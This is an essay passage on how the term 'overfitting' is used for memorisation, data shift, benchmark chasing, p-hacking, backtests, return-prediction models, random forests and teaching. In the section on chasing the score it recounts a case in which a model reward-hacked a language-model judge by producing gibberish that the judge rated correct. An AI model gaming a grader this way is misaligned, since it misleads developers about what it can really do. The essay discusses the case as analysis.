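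Whether models memorise a rare text depends on whether it has unusual wording or few copies in the training set. A passage with unusual wording may still occur there hundreds of times. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a review, reports that models seldom memorise passages with few copies. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied both duplicated and rare passages in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They found that models partly forget duplicated passages as they train on other text, which is why these passages need so many copies to be memorised.

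*Memory Dial* (2026) concludes that sequences of common words are easier to memorise than sequences of rare ones. The evidence is weak because common words are also easier to guess. When the researchers made training favour memorisation more strongly, the loss on the rare sequences fell the most.

A model that recites a passage has a lower loss on it than on comparable new text, so it is overfitted to that passage if overfitting means a gap between the two losses. Recitation alone isn't overfitting if the term means worse predictions on new text. Reciting a passage can still violate someone's privacy or copyright, even if the model predicts new text well.

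### Failing when the data change

People also call a model overfitted when it works where its developers built it and fails elsewhere. In 2015, a reader commenting on Cook's *A subtle way to over-fit* suggested that a self-driving car with years of trouble-free driving might be "overfitted to the particular area or climate". In eawe's post, the term also covers training data that don't represent the cases the model will be used on.

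Suppose somebody fits a straight line to a million observations from the coin example. The line is practically y = 2x, and its training error and risk are both 1, so it has no generalisation gap. If the line is then used in another town, where every outcome is 5 higher, its average squared error is 26. The line has no unnecessary term and has fitted almost no noise, and another million observations from the first town wouldn't improve it.

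According to eawe, too much capacity and unrepresentative data produce similar learning curves. That is true only if the validation cases come from the new setting. They usually come from the original source, in which case the validation error in the two-town example stays level with the training error and doesn't reveal the problem. An engineer can tell the two problems apart by testing the model on fresh cases from the original source. If it does well on those and badly in the new setting, the data have changed.

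The same test works outside engineering. *Until you get punched in the face*, a 2026 Useful Fictions essay about drawing the wrong lessons from experience, includes the story of Alvea, a pandemic medicine company that the essayist co-founded. Alvea raised about $20 million very quickly in early 2022, as the Omicron variant spread. The founders concluded that investors loved them and waited too long to raise more, which contributed to the company's closure. The essay treats this as a lesson drawn from too little experience. But if other vaccine companies also raised money easily in early 2022, Alvea's single case accurately reflected funding conditions at the time, and the mistake was to expect the same conditions a year later.

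### Chasing the score

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, discussed on the Dwarkesh Podcast why language models do better on benchmarks than in real work. He suggested that developers, without quite intending to, design training tasks that resemble the benchmarks they want a new model to do well on. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that the real reward hackers were the researchers. Anatol Wegner, commenting in a newsletter, described the models as "effectively overfitting to the test".

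This can happen without contamination or repeated use of one test set. If a model trained in this way does just as well on newly written questions of the same kind, its benchmark score is accurate, but the benchmark covers only a small part of what people want from the model. If the score drops on the new questions, contamination or repeated use of the test set is the more likely explanation.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. Patrick (2020), in *the overfitting pardox*, an article about advertising, attributes the law to overfitting. hexagr's *Too much efficiency makes everything worse* (2025) quotes an essay by the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein that also connects the two. The essay's example is standardised testing, which leads schools to neglect broader skills and teach pupils to do well in tests.

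Training error measures how well a model predicts, but it becomes less reliable once the fitting procedure makes it the target. In that respect, overfitting is a special case of Goodhart's law. Overfitting can't explain the whole law, because a measure can mislead even when it carries over perfectly to new cases.

Karpathy gave an example on the Dwarkesh Podcast in which developers were training a model to solve mathematics problems, with a second language model judging its solutions. The scores suddenly became perfect. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge rated as certainly correct. The problem was a gap between the judge's scores and whether the solutions were correct, rather than between old and new problems, since the trick would presumably have worked on new problems too. Training on more problems wouldn't have closed that gap. Developers can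 train the judge to mark this string as wrong, but Karpathy expects the new judge to have other weaknesses.

He thought the judge made this mistake because its training data contained no such text. If he was right, two of the everyday meanings of overfitting apply to the incident, because the judge failed on data unlike its training data and the other model raised its score by exploiting that failure.

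### Reporting the analysis that worked

The psychologists Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall call p-hacking "procedural overfitting". *Big little lies* defines p-hacking as anything a researcher does to turn a non-significant p-value into a significant one. *The psychology of experimental psychologists* illustrates it with a study that correlates performance on a learning task with four measures of another ability. If no real correlation exists and the four tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5 per cent level is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 per cent. Dropping outliers or analysing men and women separately raises that chance further.

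This is overfitting in the same sense as Freedman's screened regression, because the selection picks out accidents of the sample. But the published result may be a single correlation with nothing unnecessary in it, so a reader can't find the fault by inspecting the model. A larger sample would make the spurious correlations smaller but leave the 18.5 per cent unchanged. Repeating exactly the same analysis on new people from the same population can expose the problem, as can a full list of the analyses the researchers tried. Without either, readers have to rely on hints, such as the arbitrary-looking model with several significant interactions that the 2025 guide *Can I trust this paper?* warns about.

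Yarkoni has admitted to p-hacking. A 2005 brain-imaging study by Yarkoni and colleagues reported correlations of about 0.75 between brain activity and people's choices. In *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, Yarkoni wrote that some of the study's analysis settings were essentially arbitrary. Yarkoni added that its explanations were so naive that the results would have meant almost nothing even if they had been statistically sound, a problem that replication would not have fixed.

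Investors have the same problem with backtests, which apply a trading rule to past prices. In September 2026, the investment site BestFolio published *Overfitting*, a reply to a reader who had called its main strategy an "overfitting masterpiece". The company compared 700 settings of the strategy, and its published settings ranked second. They would rank high if somebody had picked them for their past results, but also if they were good settings. Settings that ranked higher before 2019 did not tend to do better afterwards, which suggests that the earlier differences were mostly luck, although the market may also have changed. A change in the market would be the better explanation if the ranking in alternate years before 2019 predicted the ranking in the years between.

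A 2011 post on the blog mathbabe, also titled *Overfitting*, explicitly gives the word a second meaning: trusting one's model too much. This is common in finance, where weak signals make it easy to see patterns that aren't there. But overconfidence is a fault in the user, who can put too much trust in even a very simple model, such as a flat line.

### Learning too much from a few cases

The Useful Fictions essay describes poker players who overfit after losing a couple of big pots with a pair of jacks or queens. From then on they bet so much with these hands that everyone folds and they win very little. The odds haven't changed, but the players have replaced a sound rule with a worse one because of a few unlucky results, much as five coin tosses bent the fourth-degree polynomial away from the straight line.

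The essay's main example is less clear. Ronda Rousey, a mixed martial arts fighter, won 12 fights in a row with roughly the same plan and then lost two. According to the essay, the sport encourages overfitting because fighters have only one to three bouts a year, each with a lot at stake. A fighter with a 78 per cent chance of winning each bout would win 12 in a row about one time in twenty, so luck could have contributed to the streak. But Holly Holm, the first to beat Rousey, won by keeping her distance and using leg kicks, an obvious answer to the plan. The plan may still have worked as well as before against opponents like the first twelve.

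Forecasters of American presidential elections have good data on only about a dozen elections. Caldwell points out in *Thoughts on the Human Aspect of Overfitting* that forecasters make many decisions about a model by hand, with those elections in mind, and calls the result "human overfitting". This is close to the technical meaning because the forecaster is part of the fitting procedure. Only predictions published before an election can show how closely the forecaster's decisions were fitted to past elections.

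Other everyday uses are further from the technical meaning. Karpathy said that children "haven't overfit yet", whereas adults keep returning to the same thoughts. He had been describing how language models lose variety, and his example was that ChatGPT knows roughly three jokes. But a person can always tell the same three jokes without misjudging anything. Overfitting shows up as wrong answers to new questions, whereas a loss of variety would show up if someone asked the same question many times.

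Eight days later, *5 AI Failure Modes Shared By Humans* (Leslie, 2025) drew on the same interview but listed the loss of variety and overfitting as separate failures. Leslie wrote that we "overfit our mental models to our own lives", becoming experts on our own small world and misreading situations outside it. This is a failure under changed data, since such people may judge their own world very well.

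These comparisons also assume that remembering details stops people from seeing general patterns. Karpathy thinks it does, and considers our poor memory an advantage. But machine learning models can fit their training data exactly without harm, and the same might be true of people. The Santa Fe Institute's *Upending assumptions about learning inspired by an AI phenomenon* describes a proposed framework for testing whether people learn by remembering every experience, including details that seem irrelevant.

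### Should people use the word so loosely?

Most of these uses describe something that fits particular cases at the expense of the general one, and the comparison can help people recognise this pattern in unfamiliar places. *Overfitting in Human Behavior* finds it in exam coaching, overcomplicated sociology, conspiracy theories and the imitation of billionaires who put butter in their coffee. *The Problem with Everything*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes overfitting as rejecting good theories to accommodate bad data. It likens this to "exceptionalism", its name for a flaw in people who pride themselves on their lack of restraint and principle. Such examples can teach someone who knows nothing about statistics that success on old cases is weak evidence for a rule that was shaped to fit them.

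The objection is that the word also suggests a remedy, usually more data or a simpler model, and the remedies differ:

| Problem | Do more cases from the same source help? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| The model recites training texts | Yes, by diluting them | Removing duplicates |
| The data have changed | No | Cases from the new setting |
| The score has replaced the aim | No | A better measure of the aim |
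| Researchers reported the best of many analyses | Only if they stop searching | Fixing the analysis in advance |
| Someone learned too much from a few cases | Yes | Giving more weight to what was known before |

Wei and colleagues tested a larger training set as a remedy for recitation. Models memorised the same inserted texts less well when the training set had 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion.

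Calling a model "overfitted" can lead people to a remedy that makes its predictions worse. In the two-town example, somebody who hears the word might replace the straight line with a simpler model, the flat line y = 4, which would raise the average squared miss in the second town from 26 to 31.3. Saying that the line fails in the second town would take only a few more words and would prompt people to collect data there.

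## How do mixed meanings mislead arguments about generalisation?

People rarely say which meaning of overfitting they are using, so an argument can start with one and finish with another. For example, someone might argue that a model is overfitted because it fits noisy training data exactly, that overfitted models predict badly, and that this model therefore predicts badly. The first step is right if overfitting means an exact fit to noise, but the second is right if it means bad prediction. No single meaning makes both steps right for every model, and the conclusion can be false.

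### One data set, four models

Suppose an outcome equals one input plus noise, and both the input and the noise are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An analyst has 100 observations, along with thousands of other inputs that have nothing to do with the outcome or with one another. The analyst considers four models:

- the zero rule, which ignores the data and always predicts 0;
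- the one-input regression, which is least squares on the input that matters;
- the fifty-input regression, which adds 49 irrelevant inputs;
- the exact fit, which is the minimum-norm solution with the real input and 10,000 irrelevant ones, each with a variance of 0.001.

The formulas for least squares and exact fits in earlier sections give these expected errors:

| Model | Training error | Same-inputs error | New-inputs error |
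|---|---|---|---|
| Zero rule | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One-input regression | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Fifty-input regression | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.02 |
| Exact fit | 0 | 2 | about 1.03 |

The last figure is an approximation. The 10,000 irrelevant inputs have a total variance of 10, and together they act like a ridge penalty of 10 on the real input, whose squares add up to about 100. The slope therefore shrinks from 1 to about 100/110, or 0.91. This shrinkage adds about 0.008 to the error, chance variation in the slope adds another 0.008, and the noise stored in the irrelevant inputs adds 0.010.

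Which of these models is overfitted? The answers below use new inputs unless they say otherwise:

| Meaning of "overfitted" | Zero rule | One input | Fifty inputs | Exact fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has superfluous terms | no | no | yes | yes |
| Training error far below the noise variance | no | no | yes | yes |
| Fits noisy data exactly | no | no | no | yes |
| Large gap between training and new error | no (0) | no (0.02) | yes (1.52) | yes (1.03) |
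| Large gap when the training inputs recur | no (0) | no (0.02) | yes (1.00) | yes (2.00) |
| A model with fewer inputs predicts better | no | no | yes | yes, by 0.02 |
| Error far above the minimum of 1 | yes | no | yes | no |

The one-input regression is not overfitted under any of the meanings, and the fifty-input regression is overfitted under all of them except the exact fit. The remaining disagreements are about the other two models. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a textbook chapter, defines overfitting as a large generalisation gap. Judged by that gap, the best of the four models is the zero rule. Its gap is zero because it never used the training data, but its error is double the minimum.

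Whether the fifty-input regression or the exact fit predicts better depends on which inputs come next. If the 100 observations describe 100 fields, the fifty-input regression is better for predicting next year's yields in the same fields (1.50 against 2.00). For other fields the exact fit is much better (1.03 against 2.02), and the fifty-input regression does slightly worse than always predicting 0. Two analysts could therefore rank these models in opposite orders without either making a mistake.

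*Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* points out that the same-inputs error is the same for every exact fit. If the irrelevant inputs had a variance of 1 instead of 0.001, the exact fit's same-inputs error would still be 2, but its new-inputs error would rise from 1.03 to 2.00. On new cases, this model with 10,001 coefficients would then behave almost exactly like the zero rule.

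### Finance: is complexity a virtue?

Something similar may have happened in a much-discussed study of the stock market. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) forecast the monthly return on American shares from 15 variables, such as the dividend-price ratio, inflation and the previous month's return. They turned these into as many as 12,000 randomly chosen wave functions and fitted the model to as little as 12 months of data. The forecast determined how much to invest, and they judged the results by the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above the interest on cash divided by the standard deviation of that return. According to the abstract of the 2021 version, Sharpe ratios generally rise as the model gains parameters, and much of the gain comes from a "remarkable ability to predict recessions".

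In a set of slides, Malamud presents a profitable model with 12,000 parameters as an answer to traditional econometricians, who would think such a model "prone to overfit" and expect it to fail on new data. Here "overfit" combines having too many parameters with predicting badly. The model's profits refute the claim that too many parameters must lead to bad predictions, but they don't show that the model found a pattern in the 15 variables.

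Kelly and Malamud have also used the word more narrowly. CXO Advisory's *Benefit of Complexity in Machine Learning Models* (2023) summarises a paper they wrote with two colleagues, which divides the gap between performance on training data and on new data into overfitting and "limits to learning". If the dividing line is the Bayes error, the fifty-input regression's gap of 1.52 consists of 0.50 of overfitting and 1.02 of limits to learning. For the exact fit, the figures are 1.00 and 0.03. By this definition, the exact fit is twice as overfitted as the regression but predicts far better, so the amount of overfitting does not measure harm to a model's predictions.

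Nagel (2025) examines what the model learned in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*. An exact fit of this kind forecasts the next return with a weighted sum of the 12 returns it was trained on. A past month's return gets more weight the more closely the 15 variables in that month resemble their current values. Over a long record, the forecast would average what happened after similar conditions, possibly decades apart. Within 12 months, the closest match is usually the latest month, because most of the variables change slowly. Recent returns therefore get the largest weights, which makes the strategy a form of momentum trading that invests more after prices have risen. When the variables fluctuate more, every past month looks less similar, so the weights shrink and the strategy invests less. Nagel calls the result volatility-timed momentum and attributes the strategy's retreat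 before recessions to the same mechanism.

The weights don't depend on the returns at all. That alone doesn't prove that nothing was learned, because the same is true of ordinary least squares, which learns well enough from long records. Nagel therefore ran two tests with altered data. In one, Nagel added an artificial component to the returns so that they tended to reverse. In the other, Nagel kept the real returns but randomly flipped the signs of the monthly surprises in the 15 variables, which destroys most of their power to predict and leaves their persistence and volatility intact. The table gives information ratios, which divide the average return that the market doesn't explain by its variability:

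| Strategy | Real data | Returns that reverse | Scrambled variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fit with 12,000 functions | 0.26 | −0.19 | 0.23 |
| Simple volatility-timed momentum | 0.39 | −0.43 | 0.39 |

The exactly fitted model still followed a momentum strategy when momentum lost money, and it did almost as well with scrambled variables as with real ones. The loss in the first test was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard (t = −1.8). Scrambling leaves some information in place, since the variables' volatility could itself help to predict returns. Even so, both results are hard to explain if the model had learned its strategy from the data.

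In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (2025), Kelly and Malamud reply that the recent challenges "ultimately have little bearing" on their theory or findings. The strategy had failed in their own placebo test, which used artificial variables as persistent as the real ones. Nagel answers that those variables had constant volatility, so the model could no longer time its bets by volatility. Nagel has the better argument here, because the placebo removed the feature that the mechanical explanation depends on.

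Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, compare the model with an even simpler forecast, the average return over the same 12 months. These are the Sharpe ratios:

| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Investing according to the 12-month average | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
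| Exact fit with 12,000 functions | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The exact fit's squared error over the whole period was about 1 per cent larger than that of the 12-month average. Gelman's definition requires that a simpler model predict better, so the exact fit is overfitted if the score is squared error but not if it is the Sharpe ratio. Neither difference is large. The 12-month average is also a weak benchmark, because if the true mean never changed, estimating it from 12 months would add a twelfth, or 8 per cent, to the lowest possible squared error.

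Guo and colleagues found double descent in the return data, but their explanation shows that error can fall even when a model learns nothing. If the inputs are independent, have equal variance and cannot predict returns, the exact fit's only excess error is its variance, which shrinks as the model grows. With two parameters per month, the error is double the minimum, and with a thousand it is only 0.1 per cent above the minimum. The error falls because the forecast approaches a constant, as it did in the four-model example when all the inputs had the same variance.

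In a third kind of placebo test, they replaced the inputs for each forecast with a stretch from a randomly chosen period. For this test they included an intercept and chose the ridge penalty by validation. The model with the real inputs had a lower Sharpe ratio than about two thirds of the placebo runs.

Part of this dispute is about the word "complexity". Guo and colleagues measure it by effective degrees of freedom, which reflect how strongly the fitted values respond to the outcomes. A model with 1,000 inputs and an enormous penalty has about one, while a regression with 15 inputs, an intercept and no penalty has 16. Kelly and Malamud also distinguish "nominal" from "effective" complexity. Given that distinction, it can be true both that adding parameters improved the results and that the model did well because it was nearly a constant. Guo and colleagues' measure is limited here because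 it applies to the training months, where an exact fit always has as many degrees of freedom as there are months. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar proposed a version calculated at new inputs, which suits this case better.

Better definitions can't settle whether the 15 variables contain a signal that a large model could find in 12 months. The placebo tests suggest they don't. The critics also don't fully agree about what the model does instead, since Nagel emphasises the volatility timing and Guo and colleagues think the 12-month average explains most of the performance.

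Whether large models help elsewhere in finance is a separate question. In his June 2025 draft, Nagel called the apparent virtue of complexity "an illusion". He dropped the phrase from the abstract of the August version and wrote in the text that complexity may still have virtues in return prediction. He mentions a more promising case, a study of many individual shares in which 360 months of training data gave much better results than 12.

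### Medicine: when a perfect training score means nothing

Doctors and statisticians often judge a risk model by its discrimination, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation*, Barreñada and colleagues (2024) examined random forests that had near-perfect AUCs on their training patients and still had competitive AUCs on test patients.

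A reader who sees only the training result might call such a forest overfitted, while one who sees the test result might disagree. A simplified forest shows why the training result is so uninformative. Suppose each tree uses a random resample of the patients and keeps growing until every group contains only sick or only healthy patients. Any given patient appears in about 63 per cent of the resamples, and the trees grown on those resamples return that patient's actual outcome. The other 37 per cent of trees base their predictions on similar patients.

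Suppose those other trees give an average risk of 30 per cent for a certain kind of patient. In the training data, a sick patient of this kind gets a predicted risk of 63 + 0.37 × 30, or 74 per cent, and a healthy one gets 11 per cent. A new patient of the same kind gets 30 per cent, because no tree was trained on that person's outcome. With enough trees, every sick training patient gets a predicted risk of at least 63 per cent and every healthy one at most 37 per cent, so the training AUC would be 1 even if the outcomes had been assigned at random.

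The gap is equally unhelpful here, because if the best possible AUC for a disease is 0.85, every such forest has a gap of at least 0.15, however good its predictions. Curth borrows the term "spiked-smooth" for these forests' predictions, which have a spike at each training case.

If the training AUC is uninformative, a perfect one doesn't show that the model is bad. But the spikes still matter to anyone who uses the predictions for the training patients themselves. Researchers who estimate treatment effects sometimes do this when they use machine learning to fill in quantities that a later analysis needs. Curth recommends that they keep splitting their samples, so that no patient's prediction comes from a model trained on that patient's own outcome.

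A good test AUC also doesn't show whether the predicted risks are accurate, because it depends only on the order of the predictions. Halving every patient's predicted risk would leave the AUC unchanged but could mislead every doctor who relied on the numbers. A calibration check on new patients would test whether a forest's risks are accurate and whether shallower trees would give better ones.

### Teaching: six pieces of "terrible advice"

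Recht's objections to the bias-variance trade-off belong to a wider complaint about what students learn. In a second post, Recht lists six lessons from a first course in machine learning that still appear in popular textbooks, and calls all of them "terrible advice". They look less alike once each has a definite meaning:

| Lesson, in paraphrase | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| A model that fits its training data exactly won't generalise | False as a rule: the exact fit above has an error of 1.03 on new inputs |
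| High-capacity models don't generalise | False as a rule: a network able to fit random labels classified 86 per cent of new photographs correctly |
| A good test error requires regularisation | Depends on what counts as regularisation |
| Accepting some training errors can reduce test error | True: the one-input regression beats the exact fit |
| Good prediction balances bias and variance | True for some families of models, false for others |
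| Checking a test set too often leads to overfitting | Possible, but the effect was small in most public competitions |

Recht is right about the first two lessons, which allow no exceptions. The fourth says only that something *can* happen, and it plainly can.

Whether the third lesson holds depends mostly on how regularisation is defined. The analyst in the four-model example applied no penalty to the exact fit, but the minimum-norm rule keeps coefficients small, and the irrelevant inputs had the same effect on the slope as a ridge penalty. The lesson holds only if regularisation includes such effects as well as explicit penalties.

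Recht offers a four-step procedure in place of the lessons: collect a large data set, split it into training and test sets, find as many models as possible that fit the training set exactly, and choose the one with the lowest test error. The third step rests on the empirical assumption that at least one of the exact fits will be good. In the example, it would allow only the exact fit, whose error is 0.02 higher than that of the one-input regression. If the irrelevant inputs all had a variance of 1, the difference would be 0.99. Recht concedes that there is "a lot of magic" in this step, and elsewhere recommends choosing among models that fit the training data *well*, which would include the one-input regression.

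Hanada (2026) and Recht would both start with a large model in practice, although Hanada's lecture notes, *Deep Learning for Physicists*, seem to teach exactly what Recht opposes. Hanada illustrates overfitting with a polynomial that passes through every point, and writes that "we should eliminate unnecessary parameters". He then explains that anyone who knows which parameters are unnecessary doesn't need deep learning, and that everyone else should start with plenty of parameters and add a mechanism, such as weight decay, that suppresses the ones they don't need. Much of the apparent conflict disappears because Hanada uses "eliminate" to mean "keep small".

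They still disagree about whether a large model needs an explicit mechanism of this kind. That is a factual question, and the answer varies from case to case. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, weight decay and random cropping together raised a network's test accuracy by only three points. When Kim and colleagues trained language models repeatedly on limited text, retuning that included much stronger weight decay made larger models better than smaller ones.

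Hanada's running example shows how the word "overfitting" can cover two different problems. A collection of photographs contains some white dogs but no white cats, so a network learns that white animals are dogs. Hanada calls this overfitting and recommends several remedies, including early stopping, because the validation error will rise when the network starts to learn such false patterns. That works if white cats are missing from the training set by chance and some ended up in the validation set. If the source of the photographs has no white cats, the validation set won't have any either. The false pattern then improves the validation score, and early stopping won't prevent it. Another of Hanada's remedies, adding recoloured cats to the training set, could help in both cases because it supplies the missing examples.

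### When two models tie

Adopting one definition of overfitting would easily end many of these arguments. *What is overfitting?* observes that harmless exact fits are puzzling only to people who expect simpler models to generalise better. They are not puzzling to anyone who defines overfitting as a gap between training and test error, since an exact fit to noisy data always has such a gap. But the paper's abstract warns against lightly discarding the statistician's suspicion of close fits, and connects it with the old question in the philosophy of science of whether facts that a theory was built to fit support it less than facts that it predicted.

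The view that data used to fit a model cannot also support it, which the abstract calls the null-support thesis, has some appeal in the four-model example. The exact fit would have had zero training error whatever the outcomes had been, so that score is no evidence for it. The one-input regression could have failed, because its training error would have been close to that of the zero rule if the input had been irrelevant. Its error was only half as large, which is good evidence that the input matters, even though the same data determined the slope. The thesis therefore looks wrong as a general rule, which is also the abstract's conclusion.

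The abstract keeps a narrower version of the claim, that when the evidence supports an overfitted model and a rival equally, one should choose the simpler and less overfitted of the two. Such ties are common in practice. The one-input regression and the exact fit differ by about 0.016 in expected squared error on new inputs. With 100 test cases, the standard error of the measured difference is about 0.027, so the test could easily favour the wrong model. An analyst with no other information would do better to choose the one-input regression, which is also easier to explain and needs one measurement per case instead of 10,001.
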